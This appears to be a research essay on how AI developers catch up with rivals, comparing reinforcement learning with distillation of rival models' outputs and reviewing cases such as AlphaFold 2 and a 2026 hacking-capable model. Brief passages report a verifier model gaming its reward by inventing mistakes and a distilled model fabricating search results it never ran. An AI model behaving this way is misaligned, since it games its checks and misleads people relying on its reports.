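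Qwen models are a more doubtful case because other researchers found signs that they had seen several mathematics tests. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) examined whether such leaks explain some strange results of reinforcement learning, including improvements from rewards that had nothing to do with correctness. It compared a Qwen model with Meta's Llama 3.1 on several kinds of problem. It found no leaks in two sets of logic puzzles, yet both models could often solve a puzzle if they had enough attempts. The strange results could also occur on these puzzles, so they don't require leaked questions. They seem to depend on whether the model can already solve the problem occasionally, as one would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO.

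Ordinary AI-written answers are harder to rule out as an influence. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's training data included AI-written text from the web, and reported that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It also says that the mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to a great deal of written reasoning. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly selects from solutions the base model can already produce. People wrote much of that material, and nobody has measured how much the AI-written part added.

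Long reasoning traces matter most in the dispute over o1. DeepSeek says V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. If this is accurate, the base model cannot have been trained on o1's traces, including the eight that OpenAI published.

DeepSeek also checked the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 one. The version with Alibaba's ordinary post-training scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The method therefore improved a base model that predates every public reasoning model, though the final score is less than a third of R1's. The test does not rule out the influence of ordinary GPT-4 answers, which were common on the web by 2024.

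The small gain also qualifies DeepSeek's statement that its smallest models consistently failed. Qwen2-Math-7B had specialised training in mathematics, so there were probably more problems it could solve occasionally, which would have given reinforcement learning some correct answers to reward.

### Whether the models already checked their work

DeepSeek's "aha moment" raised the question of whether reinforcement learning creates the habit of self-correction or only strengthens it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested this on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, using 500 mathematics problems and R1's prompt. Even without reinforcement learning, the base model sometimes wrote "wait", "aha" or "verify the problem". R1-Zero did so more often, but its self-corrections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

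Other studies found the same tendency in other models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B occasionally reconsidered its reasoning, though far less often than a version trained on R1's traces. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers gave models a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait". Models could then notice the error, and the researchers saw this ability throughout pretraining.

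This weakens the claim that R1-Zero invented self-correction. It doesn't show that the models learned the habit from OpenAI, because people also write "wait, that's wrong" when they work through problems on internet forums.

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training history of many models, and their results count both for and against the objection. In 18 zero RL runs whose base model hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Models can therefore gain a great deal from reinforcement learning without showing this sign of inherited reasoning traces. But 13 of 14 models adopted the word when developers trained them on another model's traces.

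The exception among the 18 was a run on Qwen3-4B, which began writing "wait" about 0.3 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Alibaba had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data in Qwen3's pretraining.

Their counts also show that recent base models are less suitable for this kind of experiment. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models almost never write "wait", while the newer Qwen3.5 base models write it 0.9 to 2 times per 1,000 tokens. The base model of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, writes it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and that of its successor, Olmo 3, about 5 times. In Olmo 3, the word appeared midway through training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. A successful zero RL run on a 2026 base model is therefore poor evidence that a follower could train reasoning without a teacher model.

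The word "wait" is only a rough marker, however. A base model could have been trained on millions of GPT-4's tidy worked solutions without learning to write it. Given the 17 runs, the gains probably did not depend on reasoning traces, but ordinary AI-written answers could have contributed.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would require a base model whose developers had published all of its training data. To exclude only reasoning traces, the data should end before September 2024. To exclude every output of a rival's model, the data should end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or the researchers should filter out later AI-written text, which is difficult to do reliably.

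The model would also have to be large enough, because DeepSeek's failures suggest that a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights may show no gain even if the method works. A negative result at that size would therefore be weak evidence against the method. Training should start without example solutions and use problems that people wrote, and the model should then be tested on an exam written after training began.

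Researchers could also measure what a rival's ordinary answers contribute by pretraining two copies of the base model, one on clean data and one with a known quantity of AI-written solutions, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. None of the experiments so far can isolate that contribution.

*Olmo 3* (2025) meets part of this standard. Its developers published the data and dealt with leaked questions by removing overlap between the reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data. But the model was trained on reasoning traces midway through, so it cannot test whether a model can learn to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B meets the date requirement, but the model was small and its full training data is not public. Pretraining a large model on old data only to settle this question would cost far more than the reinforcement learning,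 and no company has an obvious commercial reason to pay for it.

Even without such a test, the existing results make it very likely that a follower with a strong base model can reach o1's level without training on a rival's reasoning traces. The method worked with different algorithms, in several model families, for both companies and academic groups, and on a base model that predates o1. These results support the account DeepSeek gave its referees.

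### Whether anyone would have scaled it up

These experiments can't show how long a company would have taken to try the method at full scale without OpenAI's announcement, because all the published results came after it.

DeepSeek's early failures suggest that the announcement of o1 could have mattered a great deal. Suppose a laboratory thinks a method has a 50% chance of working and that, if it works, a small trial has an 80% chance of showing a gain. After a failed trial, the laboratory's estimate that the method works falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. It might well stop there, although the method would have worked on a larger model. A laboratory that had just read about o1 would be more likely to attribute the failure to the model's small size.

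The cost of the final run suggests the opposite. In the earlier example, a project with $10 million left to spend and a payoff of $30 million was worth continuing if its chance of success was above one in three. If only R1-Zero's $202,000 remained to be spent, the break-even chance would be below 1%. A company that already owned a large base model could have afforded to try the method without much confidence in it. In May 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, a base model with more than 230 billion weights, a size at which the method later worked. If money was not the obstacle, the obstacle was probably skilled researchers' limited time, the failed experiments that came first, or that nobody had made this a priority. News of a rival's success could change any of these, and the published cost of the final run gives little information about them.

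The revised *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek conducted its experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch" of o1, which might help show how o1 affected the company's work. Read literally, the statement means that DeepSeek was already running reinforcement learning from a base model in the few weeks between the release of Qwen2-Math in August and OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September. But it may mean only that the base model was older than o1, since its stated purpose was to rule out exposure to reasoning traces, a concern that would make more sense after the launch. DeepSeek's dated training logs would show which reading is right, and would be better evidence of o1's effect on DeepSeek than another successful replication.

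## Experiments and reports on training from a rival's outputs

A company can distil a rival's model by training its own model (the student) to predict the replies of the rival's model (the teacher) word by word. DeepSeek needed a very large base model to train R1-Zero without a teacher, and distillation is a cheaper way to get some of the same ability. Several research groups have published experiments that measure how much a student gains. Outsiders know about companies doing this at scale mostly from accusations, which are harder to check.

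### Copying o1 within ten weeks

The Shanghai group that had analysed o1's eight published traces took this shortcut in its next paper. In November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, Qin and colleagues reported that they had sent o1 olympiad-level problems through its paid interface and trained a model on tens of thousands of the long solutions it returned. They had to prompt o1 carefully because OpenAI restricted access to its raw reasoning. Citing OpenAI's terms of use, they said the work was strictly for research and that they would not disclose it fully.

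Their student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights that was already strong in mathematics. They first trained it on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in longer, more detailed steps, so that it learned the format. They then trained it on o1's solutions.

The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 87.2%, between o1-preview's 85.5% and o1-mini's 90.0%. The group concluded that the student had surpassed o1-preview, but a lead of one problem could easily be chance. OpenAI's own AIME score for o1-preview, 44.6%, equals 13.4 of 30 problems, so it is safer to say that the student roughly matched o1-preview. The comparison also omits the starting model's score, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result came from o1. Even so,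 a university group had matched a product then on sale in one subject, without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

A second experiment tested whether the benefits spread beyond mathematics. The group picked about 5,000 of the distilled solutions, had GPT-4o-mini translate them into Chinese, and trained a general-purpose Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples, all of them mathematics problems. Three specialists rated the model's answers to general questions before and after this training, and the scores out of 100 rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. The model also became slightly better at rejecting false premises. But it had picked up o1's careful style without gaining knowledge, and its accuracy on a set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. Its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92% to 86.5%, and in some answers it made up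 results from a search engine it had not used.

Qin and colleagues warned in the paper that developers were distilling o1 widely, often without saying so, and that laboratories relying on distillation would never build the training infrastructure they needed to make advances themselves. They worried most about young researchers, who would learn what works without learning how it works. They also scored other attempts to replicate o1 for transparency, giving R1-Lite-Preview 20 points out of 100, k0-math 16 and their own work 79. These scores measure how much a developer has documented, so a low score is not evidence that a company distilled o1.

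### A thousand traces from Gemini

Two months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how few examples a student model may need. Their team, from Stanford University, the University of Washington and two other institutions, collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. Gemini's reasoning was visible, so the team could save the traces directly.

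The researchers then reduced this collection to 1,000 questions. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They drew the final set from the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours. This excludes the time spent generating and sorting the 59,000 traces.

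The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team raised it to 56.7% by controlling how long the student reasoned. Whenever it was about to stop too early, the software replaced the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", which often led the student to recheck its answer. On the same exam, Gemini scored 60.0%, one problem more than the student, and o1-preview scored 44.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the student scored 59.6%, far below o1-preview's 73.3%.

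Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions were correct. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning more than the right answers. So few solutions, nearly half of them wrong, can't have taught the model much new mathematics. They probably drew out an ability it already had by showing it long, self-correcting attempts. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, but training on 1,000 examples chosen at random or for length alone gave much worse results.

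### The same base model with and without a teacher

Neither of these experiments shows what the student could have achieved without a teacher. DeepSeek came closest to testing that. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. They trained another copy on R1's outputs, which comprised about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

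| Model | AIME 2024 | 500 mathematics problems | GPQA | Recent programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on the AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, outside projects that trained the same base model without a teacher, got AIME scores similar to those DeepSeek got with reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the suspicion that DeepSeek, which had its own distilled models to promote, ran the reinforcement learning badly.

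*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the model to distil from. DeepSeek had to pay that cost for R1, but when a follower distils a rival's model, the rival has already paid it.

The company also distilled R1 into five other models, whose scores varied widely. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the AIME. Versions of Qwen with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6%, so most of the gain from size came by 14 billion. R1 led the 32-billion model by less in mathematics than in competitive programming, where R1 was rated 2,029 and the smaller model 1,691.

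### Why copying works better in small models

Reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from problems that a model hardly ever solves, and a small model has many such problems. A student model can learn from a teacher's solution even if it would never have found that solution itself.

A teacher's solution also carries more information than a right-or-wrong reward, because in distillation every word of the solution is a separate training target, while the reward is a single score for a whole attempt. The student's developer also saves the computing time needed for the model to write millions of failed attempts.

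Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for the limits of reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

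The researchers inferred that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, but slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. They found that distillation could widen that range by introducing new patterns of reasoning. To check whether the base model was just guessing correctly over many tries, they read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 school-level problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

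Their result mostly concerns open projects with models of 7 to 32 billion weights, and they describe it as a limit of current methods. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a teacher, starting from a model twenty times larger than the distilled 32-billion-weight model, and R1-Zero beat that model on the AIME. A base model that finds the right answer once in 128 attempts is also of little use to a customer who cannot tell which attempt is right. Still, the result helps explain why a developer with a small base model would want a teacher so much.

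### Does the teacher set a ceiling?

Qin and colleagues claimed, without testing it, that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. The claim sounds plausible because a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would make the same mistakes equally often, and real students imitate imperfectly.

Most published scores fit the claim. The table uses figures from DeepSeek and from Muennighoff and colleagues. Other teams trained the student models Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B on about 17,000 examples each. Dev2 and Dev3 are intermediate models that DeepSeek trained while developing R1.

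| Student | Teacher | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| Dev3 | Dev2 | 78.1% | 74.0% |

R1's students were far smaller than R1, however, so their lower scores may reflect their size. Dev3 had the same number of weights as its teacher, Dev2, and scored slightly higher on the AIME and on most of DeepSeek's other mathematics and programming tests. Dev3's training data included other material, so the teacher's outputs may not fully explain its higher scores. Still, Dev3 is a counterexample to the claim that a student never surpasses its teacher.

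This is probably because DeepSeek kept only Dev2's correct solutions. If a teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. A program can pick out the correct attempts, and a student trained only on those may then solve similar problems more often than one time in ten. This works only where a program can check the answer, and it doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves.

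A follower can also keep improving the student after distillation. DeepSeek did so when it turned Dev3 into R1, and other teams have done the same with models distilled from R1. Copying alone will tend to leave a company a little behind the model it copies, but further training could take the student past the teacher if the company has a checker and enough computing power.

### What companies alleged in 2026

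These experiments used openly available teachers or modest numbers of queries, whereas the accusations against Chinese companies concern much larger collections. *'DeepSeek' directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website, summarises Anthropic's February 2026 accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax held more than 16 million conversations through more than 24,000 fake accounts. That would be about 670 conversations per account, and the total would be 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models.

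The counts come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders cannot easily check how the company grouped the accounts or identified who ran them. The counts also don't measure how many conversations were used for training, since some may have been tests and a developer may discard most of what it collects, as the s1 team did.

In October, The Information, a technology news site, cited people with direct knowledge in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express carried the story, which named Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek launched on 17 October. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. On 30 September, OpenAI had written that it had found links between people connected with Moonshot and a central part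 of a distillation campaign dating from July.

If the sources are right, both companies used Astra's outputs. But "relied heavily" could mean anything from a large share of the training data to a small set of examples that made a big difference. The report also doesn't estimate how good the two models would have been without Astra, which is needed to compare outputs with other channels. OpenAI's statement is more specific about who was involved, though people associated with a company may not be acting for it.

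Anthropic claimed the same month that new safeguards had cut the harvested data by about 90% to 99%. A cut of that size to the 16 million conversations from the earlier campaigns would have left between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The s1 team needed only 1,000 examples to nearly match its teacher on one mathematics exam. A company that wants to copy many abilities into a large model needs far more, but cutting the volume by 90% probably cuts the benefit by much less, because a careful collector would give up the least useful queries first. The claimed reduction also cannot include harvesting that Anthropic failed to detect.

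Withholding the reasoning trace is only a partial defence, because researchers, including Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, have sometimes recovered reasoning that providers had hidden. Followers have also had a lawful source of traces since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs, as The Decoder noted. They therefore have a reason to query an American company's model mainly when it can do something the open models can't.

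### The Reuters document review

The best public evidence of how widespread the practice is comes from a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Reuters report as carried by The Straits Times, reported that Chinese researchers had used American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies had then developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers had prepared the results for training smaller Chinese models.

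Its examples include the second Shanghai paper on o1. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, scored and refined it, and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In a third, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI programs on a coding task, then trained a smaller model on the plans. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

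These papers are stronger evidence than the allegations because the researchers publicly described their own work. They show that researchers at Chinese universities and companies trained models on the outputs of American models. However, in all three examples the trained models were smaller than the companies' best models, and in two the models that supplied the outputs were already old. The papers do not show that any company secretly collected a leading model's outputs to train its flagship.

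People close to the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement, and both have a stake in the answer. The first view supports the case for sanctions, which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened in July, and the second gives the developers more credit for their own work.

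Chinese officials answered the complaint in July, at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed common and not illegal, but the complaint is about whose outputs Chinese companies use and how they obtain them. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper in industry, but none of those Reuters reviewed told companies to distil American models.

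### What outputs add to the news

The news that o1 worked told developers that effort on reasoning would probably succeed. o1's outputs also gave the Shanghai group ready-made training material, which it got by paying for queries, without a checker of its own. For a follower with a small base model, the outputs help more than the news. DeepSeek, knowing that reasoning models were possible, trained a model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning and reached 47% on the AIME. Using a teacher added almost 26 points. A teacher adds much less in mathematics for a follower with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, since R1-Zero came within two points of R1 without one.

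Training on a rival's outputs also helps a model write well on many subjects, which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot do because no program can mark an essay or a piece of advice right or wrong. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied partly on people to write or check examples. A rival's well-written answers could replace much of that paid work in any subject customers ask about, which may be why companies that can already train models to reason would still want them.

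A model's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it. When the Shanghai group published its second paper, it had read tens of thousands of o1's solutions and still thought that o1's breakthrough probably came partly from search. Two months later, R1 reached similar results without search, and its published method was more useful to other developers than any number of o1's answers would have been. A company that has only distilled a rival's model has a good product but can't develop the next one itself, so it must collect new outputs each time the rival improves.

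A rival's outputs also don't supply the base model or the processors to run it. DeepSeek made all six of its distilled models from models that Alibaba or Meta had pretrained and released. Replacing DeepSeek's entire reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero with a rival's outputs would have saved only about 3% of the combined computing cost of that run and the base model. A developer would save more if it spent more on reinforcement learning or had to pay for many failed runs before a successful one.

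## Cases where a capability was shown but rivals could not query the system

When a developer demonstrates a capability but keeps the system to itself, rivals learn only that the capability is possible and perhaps get a few clues about how it was achieved. DeepMind did this with a protein model in 2020, and OpenAI did it with a mathematics model in 2025. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to a model skilled at hacking.

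A rival that matches the leader a few months later may already have been working toward the same result, a case of parallel invention. Release dates alone cannot show whether this happened, but comparing the rival's design with what the leader disclosed can help.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory is slow, so biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict it from its amino acid sequence. Every two years, an assessment called CASP tests their methods. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public and compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

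DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, announced on 30 November that its system AlphaFold 2 had achieved a breakthrough at the fourteenth CASP. CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a prediction gets right. Random guesses score about 20, and a prediction with nearly every detail right scores above 90. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020), a biologist who worked on the same problem, reported that AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 and that it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins.

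AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 until the late 2020s. He described the feasibility signal soon after receiving it, writing that researchers had not known how far away a solution was, and "now we do know, that a solution is possible". In his view, most of the remaining work was now engineering, where competent people know which pieces they need and only have to ask whether they can afford them.

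DeepMind also gave a talk on 1 December. AlQuraishi complained that it "barely resembled a methods talk", but it contained real clues. A team at the University of Washington later listed five features of AlphaFold 2 that it had learned from the conference:

- The network reads the sequences of related proteins directly. Earlier methods first reduced them to statistics.
- It uses attention, a mechanism familiar from language models, which lets distant parts of the chain exchange information.
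- It keeps one set of data on the sequences and another on the distances between pairs of positions, and passes information back and forth between them.
- It then refines the atoms' coordinates with a kind of network that treats a protein the same way however it is turned in space.
- Training adjusts the whole network at once, according to the errors in the final structure.

The slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), also named the databases the system used and described them all as public, so rivals could rule out a secret dataset. AlQuraishi gathered that training took several weeks on about 128 of Google's specialised processors. DeepMind did not release its code or weights, and AlQuraishi could not tell how the network turned distances into coordinates. The speakers promised a peer-reviewed paper but gave no date.

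The Washington team came from David Baker's laboratory, which had come second at CASP. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) describe working "in the absence of a published method". They built networks that combined the five features in different ways. One that exchanged information between two sets of data, as DeepMind's design did, performed considerably better than their own CASP entry. They then added a third set, for three-dimensional coordinates, and let information flow among all three throughout. They understood AlphaFold 2 to start on coordinates only after it had finished with the other two sets.

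They called the result RoseTTAFold and posted a first version of the paper on 15 June 2021, 196 days after DeepMind's talk. On the CASP proteins it clearly outperformed the other leading methods but was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The structures of the CASP proteins were no longer secret, so a separate blind test is better evidence that RoseTTAFold worked. In that test, on 69 newly measured proteins of medium or high difficulty released in May and June 2021, it did better than every other public prediction server.

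In *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, UW Medicine claimed that the RoseTTAFold team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, but in their paper Baek and colleagues said only that RoseTTAFold's accuracy approached DeepMind's. They suggested that hardware partly explained the gap. Their graphics cards had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on pieces totalling 260 positions. RoseTTAFold made a prediction in about ten minutes on one card after a database search, whereas DeepMind had reported using several processors for days.

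The RoseTTAFold preprint appeared a month before DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 paper and code on 15 July 2021, so neither can explain RoseTTAFold's results. Training on AlphaFold 2's outputs cannot explain them either, because DeepMind had submitted predictions for fewer than a hundred CASP proteins. A public archive already held well over 100,000 measured structures, which are better training data than predictions.

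Baker's group might have succeeded without DeepMind, since most of the components were already available. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on networks that refine coordinates directly. He and another team had each built systems trained end to end, from sequence to structure, and other researchers had recently published a suitable network for three-dimensional data. But Baek and colleagues started from the features DeepMind had disclosed, and Baker told *Science*, in a remark that GeekWire repeated, "Our work is really based on their advances." Because scientists compete for credit, this admission is more believable than a denial would be.

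It is harder to say how much time the demonstration and the clues saved the group. In 2018 AlQuraishi forecast that the typical error would fall to about 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) by 2022. After seeing the second-best entry at the end of 2020, he thought this forecast would have been about right without AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold did much better than that entry by mid-2021, so the group probably saved a year or more. This estimate rests on the forecast of one expert, who had misjudged the arrival of AlphaFold 2 by most of a decade.

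DeepMind had been more open after the previous CASP, in 2018. Its two talks then gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce the first AlphaFold right away, according to AlQuraishi, and Baker's group relied on a very similar system at the next CASP. In 2020 DeepMind said less, and one of the strongest academic groups needed six and a half months to get close. Having less detail may have slowed other groups, but AlphaFold 2 was also a much larger advance than the first.

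### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth seven points each, and most of the marks are for proofs. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months, and in 2026 it kept a stronger one unreleased too. Outsiders could read the 2025 proofs but could not query the model.

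OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and said the model had worked in ordinary language without tools. This revealed little about the method. But no simple program can mark a proof written in prose, so the score gave rivals reason to believe that OpenAI had found a way around the limits of verifiable rewards.

Two days later, Google announced that a version of its Gemini model called Deep Think had also scored 35 points, as marked by the Olympiad's own graders. Google must already have been developing the system, since two days is too short to build one. By the end of July, ByteDance had described Seed-Prover, which solved five of the six problems by writing proofs in a formal language that a program can check. That month, the researchers Huang and Yang argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, could win gold if it checked and revised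 its own solutions.

Several groups had reached about the same level independently. They look closer in timing than they were because the International Mathematical Olympiad takes place once a year, and a company that was ready in April would still have reported in July. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had also reached silver-medal level in 2024, which made gold the obvious next target for all of them.

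DeepSeek followed in November, about four months after the two announcements. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team dealt with the lack of a checker. Mathematicians graded machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier model to give the same grades. The verifier could earn its reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but inventing the mistake. The team therefore trained another model to judge whether the mistakes were real, which raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1.

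The verifier's grade then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. The team also rewarded that model for judging its own work honestly:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-criticism

The model earns 0 for a worthless proof that it calls perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof that it calls worthless with sound reasons, and 1 for a perfect proof that it recognises as perfect. It therefore gains by looking for its mistakes and fixing them before it answers.

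DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the six Olympiad problems and earned 35 points. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human. It began with 64 proofs of each problem, reviewed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The conditions were easier than Google's in July, because the Olympiad problems had been public for four months and DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs.

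Shao and colleagues called Google's result an "existence proof that LLM-based verification of complex proofs is achievable". They did not mention OpenAI's Olympiad model. A gold-medal score shows that a system can write good proofs, but not how its developer trained it. DeepSeek drew its conclusion about the method from the result alone, or from the result and Google's few remarks about training. Members of Google's Deep Think team also published a set of 60 proof problems with the scores of several models, and DeepSeek used it to show that its model beat Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half.

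Still, DeepSeek had been working on machine-written proofs before July, and in April it had published a system for formal proofs. Its new project required expert graders, three kinds of training and several rounds of improvement. DeepSeek could have done all this in four months, but it probably started before July. It says its own model wrote the first proofs for the experts to grade. However, Google began selling a weaker version of Deep Think in August, which made outputs from related models available, so distillation is harder to rule out here than in AlphaFold's case.

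### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working attacks on them, and said it would not make the model generally available. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic gave access to eleven large American organisations for defensive work and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. On 2 June it added about 150 more. Its terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was among the first partners but had access only for security work.

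The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on a defended company.

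Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and attributed the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. This explanation gives rivals little to copy, but it implies that any company whose models were improving in those general ways would soon see the same ability appear.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack by May, at most 54 days after Anthropic's announcement. DeepSeek, even with a head start, took at least two weeks longer than that to follow o1-preview. OpenAI had to finish and test GPT-5.5 before releasing it, so the model's abilities almost certainly predate the announcement. GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview on other measures. It scored 40.7 against 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks, and produced working attacks for 120 of 898 real flaws, against 157 for Mythos Preview. This is about the pattern we would expect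 if two companies were improving their models in similar ways, a few months apart.

Chinese developers were further behind. Mosk cites the institute's estimate that two open-weight models, which anybody can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. The two were DeepSeek's V4, released on 24 April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench. V4 came out 17 days after the announcement, too soon to have been a response to it.

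Mosk counted the software flaws that companies disclosed each month. By June, firms with early access to the model were disclosing more than four times their 2025 average. Chinese technology firms such as Huawei and Lenovo could not use the model, but they could read the announcement and had Chinese models to work with. Their disclosures showed no comparable rise. Chinese law restricts what they may publish, though Mosk found no sign that the rules had tightened. His data measure the use of AI to find flaws, so they are weak evidence on whether the news helped Chinese laboratories build better models.

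### Why a lag cannot identify its cause

An estimated lag, such as the institute's four to seven months, appears to measure how fast rivals copy. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

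A follower that learns nothing from the leader can have the same lag as one that depends on it. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on some index of capability. One follower also gains 15 points a year through its own research but started four months late, so it stays 5 points behind. Another gains only 9 points a year through its own research, plus an amount from learning from the leader that grows with the gap, as in Gan's model of diffusion. If it learns 1.2 points a year for every point of the gap, it gains 6 points a year from the leader when it is 5 points behind. Its total gain is then 15 points a year, so its lag also settles at four months.

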